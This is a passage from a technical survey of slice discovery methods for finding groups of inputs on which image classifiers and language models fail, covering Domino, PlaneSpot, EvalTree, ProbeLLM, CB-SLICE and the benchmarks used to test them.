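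Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted failures in 20 models and tested several values of γ. Domino found 48% of the planted failures at γ = 5, 72% at γ = 10 and 60% at γ = 20. Someone evaluating a real model doesn't know what the failures are, so they can't choose γ this way.

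### How Domino attaches a phrase to a cluster

GEORGE and Spotlight leave the naming to a person, while Domino suggests a phrase. It can do this because its embeddings come from models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text to place an image close to a description of it. A phrase and a photograph therefore have embeddings in the same space. The procedure is as follows:

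1. Collect thousands of candidate phrases and compute an embedding for each.
2. Average the embeddings of the images in the cluster, giving more weight to those that belong to it more strongly.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. For a cluster of cars, this removes what cars in general have in common and leaves what sets these cars apart.
4. Multiply the result by each phrase's embedding, number by number, and add up the products. Return the phrase with the highest total.

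For everyday photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the candidates by putting each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For faces, they had a language model fill in the blanks in about thirty templates. For chest X-rays, they used text from radiologists' reports.

Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes how the Domino team applied the method to a widely used image classifier. Domino found and described slices of cars on which the classifier did badly, including photographs taken inside cars and photographs of racing cars. The lab notes that whether these errors matter depends on the use. A sports broadcaster would care about racing cars more than a company that makes self-driving cars would care about interiors.

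Domino returns the best-matching phrase on its list even if the list lacks the right phrase or the images have nothing in common. The phrase is therefore a suggestion for a person to check against the images.

### PlaneSpot: clustering a flat map

Plumb and colleagues noticed that few earlier methods had clustered very low-dimensional embeddings, although clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, reduces each image's embedding to two dimensions. It handles one class at a time, using features from the model being evaluated.

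PlaneSpot then adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. This makes images on which the model was unsure or wrong more likely to end up in the same cluster. PlaneSpot clusters the points with a standard mixture model and chooses the number of clusters with a formula that rewards a good fit but penalises complexity. It then ranks each cluster by its failure rate times its number of failures. For example, a cluster of 60 images with 30 failures scores 15, so it ranks above a cluster of 10 images that are all failures, which scores 10.

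PlaneSpot's two main design choices, clustering in few dimensions and including the model's confidence, both helped in tests on synthetic images of simple shapes. PlaneSpot found about 85% of the planted failures with two or four dimensions, but only 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. On a separate set of 20 models, it found 57% when it ignored confidence, 95% with a confidence weight of w = 0.025, and 87% with w = 0.1.

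### The embedding limits what clustering can find

None of these algorithms can separate items that the embedding places together, and a network may not represent properties that its task doesn't require. Sohoni and colleagues found an example in a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the model classified 40.3% of these men correctly. When GEORGE used the model's features, the cluster that best matched this group contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. When it used features from BiT, a separate network trained on a huge collection of images, the best cluster contained 68% of the blond men, and they made up 93% of it.

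BiT was worse on the other three datasets. On the handwritten digits, for example, clustering BiT's embeddings never separated out the digit 8, although clustering the model's own features with GEORGE usually did. Choosing between embeddings is also difficult without subclass labels. BiT was better on the celebrity faces, but its clusters had the lower silhouette score, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected it.

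Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the effect of the embedding by changing it while keeping Domino's clustering method the same. They measured the share of the top ten images in each discovered slice that belonged to the slice they had planted. For classifiers of everyday photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own features by almost 15 percentage points. BiT learned without text, so the advantage in this test seems to come from using a network separate from the classifier. Stanford AI Lab reports that embeddings of images and text beat image-only ones by at least nine points, but in the Domino paper a nine-point lead over BiT appears only in tests on photographs with simulated predictions.

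The classifier's own features did much better when the classifier relied on a spurious cue, because they then had to represent that cue. They may therefore work well for finding failures like the one with chest drains, but less well for finding failures on a rare subclass.

A separate network may represent some inputs poorly. CLIP probably does this with X-rays, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a replacement on 89,651 X-rays and their reports. This approach assumes that the reports mention the properties that matter. Plumb and colleagues found that Domino did worse than Spotlight on synthetic shapes but better on photographs, partly because it used CLIP. They suggest that the photographs were closer to CLIP's training data.

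Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to doubt the strongest version of Halimi and colleagues' argument that a model's own features hide the causes of its errors. A model's prediction depends only on its features, so if it fails more often on one subclass than another, the features of the two subclasses must differ to some extent.

However, this argument guarantees only that the features differ in a way that affects the prediction. Blurred images and badly lit images could both lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, with nothing to tell them apart. A clustering algorithm would then put them in one group of difficult images with no common theme. GEORGE's result on blond men may be an example, because there it clustered the images only by their position relative to the boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially picks out the images that the model got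 wrong or nearly wrong.

Sometimes the clustering is at fault instead. Plumb and colleagues found that all the methods they tested tended to merge several planted failures into one cluster. In eight of the ten such cases they examined for PlaneSpot, the failures were easy to see as separate areas on the map.

### Clustering X-rays by their level of detail

One way around the problem is to avoid learned features. Halimi and colleagues at the company AZmed use a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Long waves carry broad shapes, and short ones carry edges, fine texture and noise. The researchers average the strength of the waves at each wavelength across all directions to get a profile of each image. They then group images whose profiles have a similar shape, whatever their overall strength. This reduces the influence of differences such as detector sensitivity.

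They trained models to detect three conditions on X-rays from one American hospital system and tested them on three other collections. Their most striking result was for fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection. The model's AUC was 0.835 overall and between 0.824 and 0.863 for groups defined by age, sex or X-ray beam direction, but 0.645 in the worst group the new method found.

That group is probably less coherent than the comparison suggests. It has the same AUC as an "outlier" group, which the researchers made by merging every cluster with fewer than ten images. Its members had unusual profiles, but not necessarily similar ones. The researchers also report that differences in performance between groups had no obvious visual or demographic explanation, so a person would struggle to name the slices.

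The outlier groups still gave a useful warning in most cases. Across three conditions and three collections, the AUC was lower than average in seven of the nine outlier groups and higher in two. Halimi and colleagues report an average difference of 0.103, which treats increases and decreases alike. Subtracting the increases gives an average drop of 0.086, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 for two existing methods of detecting unusual images. The study doesn't compare the method with GEORGE, Spotlight or Domino on the same X-rays, so it hasn't shown that those methods would miss these failures.

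### CAPRA: starting from named properties

The CAPRA method of Li and colleagues deals with the naming problem by choosing the names first. The evaluator lists properties that might matter, such as age group, image quality or camera type, and a model predicts each property from the image. CAPRA then corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with recorded metadata, so that images given a 70% chance of poor quality turn out to have poor quality closer to 70% of the time. It uses the corrected probabilities to estimate how the evaluated model performs on each group. In tests on retina photographs, most of the benefit came from raising the share of images with metadata from 2% to 5%.

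Li and colleagues compared CAPRA's groups with groups based on the real metadata, using the property most closely linked to failure in each dataset: age for retina photographs, body location for skin lesions and beam direction for chest X-rays. CAPRA's groups agreed with the metadata for 83.3% of the retina photographs and 81.7% of the skin lesions. ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image areas that influenced a model, had 37.4% and 27.8% agreement. On chest X-rays, agreement was higher for ExMap (84.2%) than for CAPRA (70.5%).

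Agreement on group membership doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the performance gap between groups:

| Gap between groups, in percentage points | Retina photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real metadata | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| CAPRA | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| ExMap | 36.3 | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| Clusters based on images only | 38.6 | 51.0 | 81.3 |

Li and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, but an evaluator needs an estimate close to the real gap. By that standard, CAPRA was the best of the three methods on retina photographs and chest X-rays, though its estimate was still more than three times the real gap. On skin lesions it was the worst, and would have understated a serious gap by about two-thirds. Like schema completion, CAPRA misses failures linked to properties that nobody listed.

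## Finding slices by describing test items in words

The clustering methods group items first and name the groups afterwards, so a group may have no recognisable theme. A second family of methods mostly reverses this order by describing the items in words, grouping them by description, and then checking how often the model fails in each group. CAPRA works similarly, but the evaluator has to list the properties used to describe the items. The newer methods get these descriptions from a language model, the internal activity of the model being evaluated, or a person who labels a few examples.

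Methods that use a model's errors only in the last step define slices independently of those errors, so evaluators can compare several models on the same slices. But these methods can detect a failure only if it matches something in the descriptions, whereas clustering can separate out a failing group that nobody can name.

### EvalTree: a tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, describe a method that divides a language model benchmark into skills, from broad to narrow:

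1. **Describe each item.** A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each question with its reference answer and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". The instructions tell it to leave out details specific to the question.
2. **Embed the phrases.** Another model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. **Build the tree.** K-means divides the items into between two and ten clusters, and EvalTree keeps the number with the best silhouette score. It then divides each cluster in the same way, and continues until no division has a positive score.
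4. **Name the branches.** Working upwards from the single items, the language model summarises the descriptions below each node (branching point) in one phrase.

EvalTree still relies on clustering, but it clusters descriptions of the items, and the evaluated model's errors play no part in building the tree.

EvalTree then computes the model's accuracy at every node. A small node can have low accuracy by chance, so it applies a binomial test. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 60%, and the test gives the probability of so few correct answers if the model's true accuracy were 60%. If this probability is below 5%, the node counts as weak.

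EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and reports a weak node only if every child with at least 20 items is weak too. Otherwise it moves down and applies the same rule to the children. It never reports a node with fewer than five items.

Here is one branch with invented counts and a threshold of 60%:

| Node | Items | Correct | Accuracy | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 200 | 100 | 50% | Yes |
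| Geometry > areas and volumes | 80 | 52 | 65% | No |
| Geometry > coordinates | 30 | 12 | 40% | Yes |
| Geometry > trigonometry | 90 | 36 | 40% | Yes |
| Trigonometry > right triangles | 50 | 20 | 40% | Yes |
| Trigonometry > sine and cosine rules | 28 | 8 | 29% | Yes |
| Trigonometry > angle units | 12 | 8 | 67% | No |

Geometry is weak as a whole, but EvalTree doesn't report it, because the model does well enough on areas and volumes. EvalTree instead checks the nodes below geometry. It reports coordinates, if we assume that none of that node's children has 20 items. It also reports trigonometry, because both of the larger children are weak and the 12 questions on angle units are too few for EvalTree to consider.

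EvalTree doesn't search below a node once it has reported it, so its list of weaknesses includes the model's 40% accuracy on trigonometry but not its 29% accuracy on the sine and cosine rules. The trigonometry average hides this worse group, although the evaluator can still find it by inspecting the tree.

The test also makes it hard to detect failures in small groups. At this threshold, a node with ten items counts as weak only if the model gets at most two right, and a node with five items only if it gets them all wrong. But a tree with hundreds of nodes will contain some that look weak by chance, and EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests.

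### How well EvalTree's descriptions hold up

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. To check whether EvalTree finds the right weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues simulated the results of a model with ten known weaknesses. In one version, the simulated model had a 70% chance of answering correctly if a question tested none of the weaknesses, 14% if it tested one, and 2.8% if it tested two.

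They compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 failed and 50 correct items and asks what the model struggles with. QualEval sorts all the items into 20 broad skills. Each method listed ten weaknesses:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% |
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% |
| QualEval | 35% | 99.8% |

For each reported weakness, precision here is the share of matching questions that tested a planted weakness. For each planted weakness, recall is the share of questions testing it that matched a reported weakness. Both are then averaged over the weaknesses. The other two methods had higher recall largely because their descriptions were broad. One planted weakness was in using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree named the formulas, while TextDiff reported "properties of polynomials and their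 roots", which covers many questions that the simulated model could answer.

In this test, GPT-4o mini both decided which questions tested each planted weakness and wrote EvalTree's descriptions. If it consistently overlooks some property of the questions, that property affects neither the planted weaknesses nor the tree. The test therefore can't measure how often EvalTree misses a real weakness for this reason.

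A description can also be broader than the group of items it summarises. The researchers ran EvalTree on results from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and had GPT-4o mini pick out new questions that matched each reported weakness. Llama's accuracy was 48.7% on the new questions overall and 16.7% on those about polynomials with complex roots. But it was 46.5% on questions about numbers in different numeral systems, which EvalTree had also reported as a weakness. Llama may have scored poorly on the original numeral-systems node by chance, or the node's description may have matched many questions that are easier for the model.

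EvalTree's main weakness is that its first step gives each item only one phrase, about the skill it requires, so other properties may go unrecorded. It could easily miss a failure like the one Spotlight found on Spanish product reviews, because "judging whether a review is positive" describes the skill in any language.

A low score at a node can also come from a problem with the scoring. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and ranked 64 models at each node. At a node for "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

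GPT-4 and Claude ranked low at this node largely because many users there had made toxic requests, which the two models refused. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node, compared with 4.7% across the whole dataset. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred it in 87% of comparisons at this node and 51% overall. Nothing in the node's description suggests this, so an evaluator would have to read the requests to find out.

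### Competency Gaps: concepts from inside the model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) derives its descriptions from the internal activity of a language model. As the model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild this list from a few active features in a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to a concept that a person can recognise. A language model can then label each feature based on texts in which that feature is active.

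The Competency Gaps method measures how active each concept is in each test item, averaged over the item's tokens. From these activations it computes two quantities for each concept. The first is the model's performance on the concept:

performance = Σᵢ aᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the concept's activation in item i and mᵢ is the model's score on that item, from 0 to 1. This has the same form as Spotlight's weighted average loss, but the weights come from a concept instead of a region of the embedding space. The second quantity is the benchmark's coverage of the concept:

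coverage = Σᵢ aᵢ / (average of this sum over all concepts)

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, and a concept's activations in them are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The model gets the first question wrong and the other two right. Its performance on the concept is (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / 1.0, or 20%. If the average concept has a total activation of 4 on this benchmark, coverage is 1.0 / 4, or 0.25.

A concept with low performance is a "model gap", which is evidence of failure. If a concept has low coverage, it is a "benchmark gap", and the test has little or no evidence of whether the model fails on it. Evaluators can therefore use benchmark gaps to notice subgroups that no search through the existing errors could find.

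Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks covering factual accuracy, maths, reasoning and social bias. The ten best-covered concepts included discussions of English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams". The benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information".

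Some of the benchmark gaps are easy to confirm. The method found that SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, has little coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

The model gaps are harder to interpret. One of the lowest-scoring concepts was "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". The model did badly on questions whose text activated this concept, but that doesn't show it is bad at refusing, because the benchmarks test other things. Bohacek and colleagues warn that a concept can score badly because it is most active in the hardest questions. This may explain why the addition operator also scored low, since plus signs may be common in difficult maths problems.

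Gaps in coverage and gaps in performance can also overlap. Several concepts about refusing requests and keeping professional boundaries had low coverage, and similar concepts had low performance. If a concept is only weakly active in a few items, its performance score depends heavily on those items. The researchers dropped a random 20% of the items 100 times, and performance scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.014. But this doesn't show that a score measures the skill named in the concept's label, which is machine-written and can be wrong.

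The method's most serious limitation is that it can't detect gaps in concepts for which the sparse autoencoder has no feature. For example, a model that had learned almost nothing about a dialect would be likely to fail on it, but might have no separate representation of it. A sparse autoencoder from another model may help if that model represents the missing concept. Bohacek and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 2 2B and found similar broad themes, though the individual concepts didn't match one to one.

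### Active slice discovery: asking about a few items

A person may recognise a pattern from one or two errors but not have time to search thousands of items for more. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associated cold places with the north. An algorithm could next suggest a question about moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, for which GPT-5 wrongly gave the direction as south. A person would confirm that the two errors belong together, and the algorithm would use this answer to look for similar errors.

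The general procedure is as follows:

1. A person marks a few items as inside or outside the slice.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict membership from the numbers that a language model computes for each item.
3. The algorithm picks another item for the person to judge, often the one on which the classifier is least certain.
4. The classifier learns from the new answer, and the process repeats until the person has judged as many items as the budget allows.

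Zhang and colleagues tested this on a public set of online comments labelled for toxicity, using internal representations from Llama 3.1 8B. On several slices, choosing the items with the least certain predictions gave competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available membership labels. It also did better than choosing items at random. The 2% figure comes from a slice called "disagree", where a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. A simpler classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels.

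The method worked best for slices whose comments share particular words. With the simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments related to women or Christians. Recognition of slices based on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels. An evaluator is probably more likely to need help with these slices, because a keyword search can already find many of the comments that mention Christians.

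The 2% figure understates the labelling a real search would need. The neural network required careful tuning, and the paper reports the highest accuracy it reached on the test data. Someone without those test labels wouldn't know which settings to use or when to stop. Accuracy can also be misleading for a small slice, because a classifier that places every item outside the slice would score well without finding any of its members.

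The slices also came from labels that people had already added to the comments. The experiment therefore shows how little effort an algorithm needs to learn to recognise a known slice, but doesn't test whether the method would find an unexpected one. It doesn't measure how often a toxicity classifier failed on these slices either. In practice, the search can't start until someone notices the first few errors, and it depends on annotators agreeing about which others are similar.

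### ProbeLLM: writing new test items

The three methods above use only existing test items. If a benchmark contains only two questions of a certain kind, EvalTree can't report them as a group, however badly the model does on them. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write more questions in the areas where failures appear.

ProbeLLM starts with questions from an existing benchmark and adds one new question at a time, choosing between two strategies for each. In a "macro" step, the question writer sees a sample of the topics so far and writes a question on a different one. In a "micro" step, it makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the failure recurs. The question writer can search the web and run code to check the correct answer.

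To decide which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate a score:

score = failure rate so far + β√(ln N / n)

The failure rate is the share of wrong answers among questions derived from this candidate. Here n is the number of times the search has built on the candidate, N is the same count for the question above it in the search tree, and β controls how much the search favours unexplored areas. Suppose N is 12 and β is 0.5. A candidate that has led to six failures in ten attempts scores 0.85, while one with a single failure in two attempts scores 1.06. The search chooses the second candidate because two attempts are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

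Once its search ends, ProbeLLM has a language model describe what went wrong in each failure. It then combines each description with its question, embeds the combined text, and clusters the embeddings. EvalTree also describes items in words before grouping them, but ProbeLLM describes the error as well as the item. Another language model then summarizes each cluster, using typical failures from the middle and failures from the edge paired with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help it describe which similar questions the failure does not affect.

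Huang and colleagues ran 100 search steps on each of five benchmarks for 12 models. The models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. For four of the models, the researchers compared the number of failure clusters with the number from the original benchmarks:

| Model | Original benchmarks | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
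| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

Five people checked a sample of ProbeLLM's results. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with all the automatic decisions about whether a model's answer matched the reference. When they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. The clusters were therefore mostly coherent, but 32% to 50% of failures didn't fit into any cluster for the five models with published figures.

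Errors in the reference answers matter more for stronger models. On average across four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 got 75% of the new questions wrong, while GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, got 29% wrong. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, they would account for more than a fifth of its apparent failures.

The number of clusters also depends on which model writes the questions. In the comparison with GPT-3.5, ProbeLLM found five clusters for GPT-5.2, but it found ten when either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions. GPT-5.2's error rate was 32% on Claude's questions and 46% on Llama's. Llama is the weaker writer, so some of the extra errors may come from faulty questions. In any case, finding five clusters doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 has only five kinds of failure.

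These error rates don't estimate how often a model fails in real use, because ProbeLLM looks for questions that the model gets wrong. On four of the five benchmarks, the rate rose with deeper searches. The rates also don't show how common such questions are outside the test. One cluster for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised type of spectroscopy. Very few users would ask about it, but the failure could matter a great deal to a laboratory that relied on the model for this work.

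ProbeLLM's clusters also contain only failures, so an evaluator who wanted a failure rate for one description would need a fresh sample of matching questions. ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer, so it would miss bad advice or a harmful reply to an open-ended request unless someone added a reliable way to judge such answers.

### Two methods for images

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) presents a method for finding failures in models that locate objects in photographs. A language model generates conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and descriptions of images in the dataset. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

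The researchers compared GH-ESD with HiBug2, which gives objects short tags and searches through combinations of them. Of GH-ESD's 102 candidate slices, 74% were related to a failure that experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. A full phrase can also express relationships that tags can't, such as which object is in front of the other. But the test was easier than a real search, because the researchers had removed all errors outside the expert-defined slices. GH-ESD can also miss any condition that the language model doesn't suggest, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's list may be incomplete.

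*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) combines descriptions with clustering. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts from an image and then use those predictions to choose a class. CB-SLICE takes the images the model got wrong and clusters them by the concept predictions that contributed most to the errors.

In a set of bird photographs, one cluster contained land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds. They were photographed against water, and CB-SLICE showed that the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for them. Both features are typical of water birds, which made up about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset. The background alone does not explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

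Konforti and colleagues argue that descriptions from an outside model can mislead because they are not directly connected to how the evaluated model reached its answer. In one example, Domino's suggested words for a cluster of women's faces included "man". CB-SLICE avoids this problem, but it needs accurate concept labels and misses failures involving concepts that are not on the list. It also works only on concept bottleneck models. Developers can build one on top of an existing network, but the new model may not make the same mistakes as the original.

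## How often slice discovery finds real failures

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so it is hard to tell how many of them a slice discovery method finds. Researchers mostly either plant failures in a model and check whether the method finds them, or ask people to describe the discovered slices and then test those descriptions on other data. Planted failures are known in advance, but they may differ from natural ones. Testing descriptions works for natural failures, but it can't show which ones the method missed.

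### Domino's benchmark of 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each of their 1,235 settings consists of a dataset, a model trained on it, and at least one labelled slice on which the model does badly. They created three types of slice:

- **Rare (202 settings).** A subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- **Correlation (706 settings).** The class correlates with another attribute, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains, and the slice contains the items that break the pattern.
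- **Noisy label (327 settings).** Between 1% and 30% of the items in a subclass have the wrong label.

The evaluation of Domino, a slice discovery method, included only settings where the model's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. Domino recovered the planted slices in 36% of these settings, while no earlier method did so in more than 23%. In the settings that used photographs, Domino also ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of slice.

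In some of the misses, the method may have found a different real failure, because a trained model can have failures that nobody labelled. A method gets no credit for finding those. To deal with this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. Domino often scored higher on these models, but they also tended to have larger performance gaps, which made the slices easier to find.

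A simple baseline that groups items by their correct answer and the model's prediction did better than Domino on correlation slices. One of its groups might contain all the missed cases of collapsed lung. If the model relies on drains, most of the patients it misses have no drain, so this group already resembles the planted slice. Correlation slices make up 57% of the settings, so the benchmark tests the search for unexpected groups less than its size suggests. For rare and noisy label slices in photographs, Domino's clustering scored about twice as high as the next-best method, GEORGE, when both used the same embeddings.

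### What precision-at-10 ignores

The benchmark's main measure is precision-at-10, the share of the ten items belonging most strongly to a discovered slice that come from the planted slice. The score is the highest share that any discovered slice achieves. If the planted slice is "cars at night" and eight of the top ten images in the best slice show cars at night, the score is 0.8.

This measure ignores recall, the share of the planted slice that the method found. If there are 200 photographs of cars at night, a discovered slice with ten of them can score as well as one with all 200. The measure also ignores the other discovered slices, which may have no common theme. Someone who doesn't already know what the planted slice is would have to look through all the discovered slices.

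It also ignores every member of the slice after the top ten. Konforti and colleagues therefore measured what share of the whole slice came from the planted group. These are their results for Domino on ordinary image classifiers:

| Dataset | Top ten images | Whole slice |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds against land or water) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.75 | 0.58 |
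| MNIST-Sum (sums of two handwritten digits) | 0.44 | 0.14 |

On Waterbirds, about half of the top ten images came from the planted group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. A person might recognise the group from the top ten, but a failure rate calculated over the whole slice would mostly measure errors on images outside the group.

Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, scored between 0.66 and 0.95 for the whole slice. But it has an advantage on this measure because it clusters only errors, and failing groups make up a larger share of errors than of all images.

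### SpotCheck: planting every failure

To measure both missed failures and false alarms, Plumb and colleagues needed models whose failures were all known. They built SpotCheck, a test that uses synthetic images of simple shapes, in which the model must detect whether there is a square. To create a failure, they chose a combination of features, such as a square with a blue circle on a grey background, and mislabelled every training image that had it. They then confirmed that the model was almost never right on images with that combination and was right about 99% of the time on other images.

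They made 100 models with one to three planted failures each and let each method return up to ten slices. The scoring works as follows:

1. A returned slice matches a planted failure if at least 80% of the slice's images belong to that failure.
2. A method has found a planted failure if the slices that match it together contain at least 80% of its images.
3. The discovery rate is the share of planted failures that the method found.
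4. The false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that match no planted failure.

Plumb and colleagues also planted failures in models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. They compared PlaneSpot, Spotlight and Domino with Barlow, which uses a decision tree to find combinations of image features that go with errors:

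| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even with the looser thresholds, every method missed more than half of the planted failures in photographs. These results cover the 65 of 90 models that had learned all the failures the researchers tried to plant. The models may also have had natural failures, so there is no false discovery rate for photographs.

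Slice discovery methods probably find natural failures less often than the results on shapes suggest. The SpotCheck models got almost every image in a planted group wrong, whereas the chest X-ray model still detected many of the collapsed lungs that had no drain. Smaller performance gaps are harder for an algorithm to detect. The reported false discovery rates are also lower than they should be, because Plumb and colleagues counted only the top-ranked slices needed to reach the discovery rate and left out models for which a method found nothing.

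### Why multiple and specific failures are harder to find

Discovery rates fell for every method as the number of planted failures rose from one to three. Much of the drop came from the merging described earlier, in which a method puts several failures into one slice. Suppose a model has two planted failures with 50 images each, and a method returns one slice containing all 100. Only half of the slice belongs to each failure, so the slice matches neither, and the discovery rate is zero even though the method found every failing image. This strict scoring makes sense because a person looking at the slice would see a mixture and might not recognise either group.

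Most methods also did worse on more specific failures, which require more features to define. Each extra feature makes the group smaller. If each feature is present in half of the images, independently of the others, a group defined by five features contains about 3% of the images, and one defined by seven less than 1%. A more specific group also has more near neighbours that differ in only one feature and that the model classifies correctly.

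Spotlight was the exception, but its results depended on the minimum size of its slices. Plumb and colleagues found two settings that performed almost equally well on average, though one was better at finding broad failures and the other at finding specific ones. A single setting may therefore miss some of a model's failures. Every method also had more trouble when a failure depended on whether the square was in the upper half of the image than when it depended on other features.

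In tests on photographs, models were less likely to learn specific failures when the researchers tried to plant several at once, so Plumb and colleagues made further sets of models in which they varied only the number of failures or only their specificity. Both effects generally held. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when there was one broad failure, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several. Plumb and colleagues point out that the models in Domino's benchmark each have only one planted failure, so the benchmark may overstate how well methods work on models with more. They also cite evidence that fixing one failure often makes a model worse on others, which is especially risky if the developer doesn't know about them.

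### Testing people's conclusions

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices help people reach correct conclusions about a model's natural failures. They recruited 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model recognised objects in photographs, and the study covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each participant saw 12 slices, some from Domino, some from PlaneSpot and some made up of random errors. For each slice, they looked at 20 images and wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the model did badly.

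This produced 180 hypotheses. To test one, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs similar to the description and checked by hand which ones really matched. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 hypotheses:

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 |
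|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant. The other 44 hypotheses had fewer than 15 matching photographs, so the study provides little evidence about rare groups. The test may have slightly favoured Domino, because groups that it finds with CLIP may also be easier to retrieve with CLIP.

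The three people who saw the same slice often described it differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. If an evaluator asks only one person to describe a slice, the answer could therefore depend on who is asked.

### Why a coherent slice can be misleading

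Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices were about equally coherent, judging by how many images matched the hypotheses, but Domino's led to many more correct hypotheses. Coherence also didn't predict whether an individual slice's hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of a slice's 20 images matched the hypothesis, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% across all Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

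An example from Plumb and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a model misses the zebras in 20 of 200 photographs that show zebras with people. A slice discovery method could return just those 20. A viewer would see that they all show zebras with people and might conclude that the model nearly always fails on such images, when it fails on only 10% of them. If the model also misses 10% of other zebras, the presence of people makes no difference to its failure rate.

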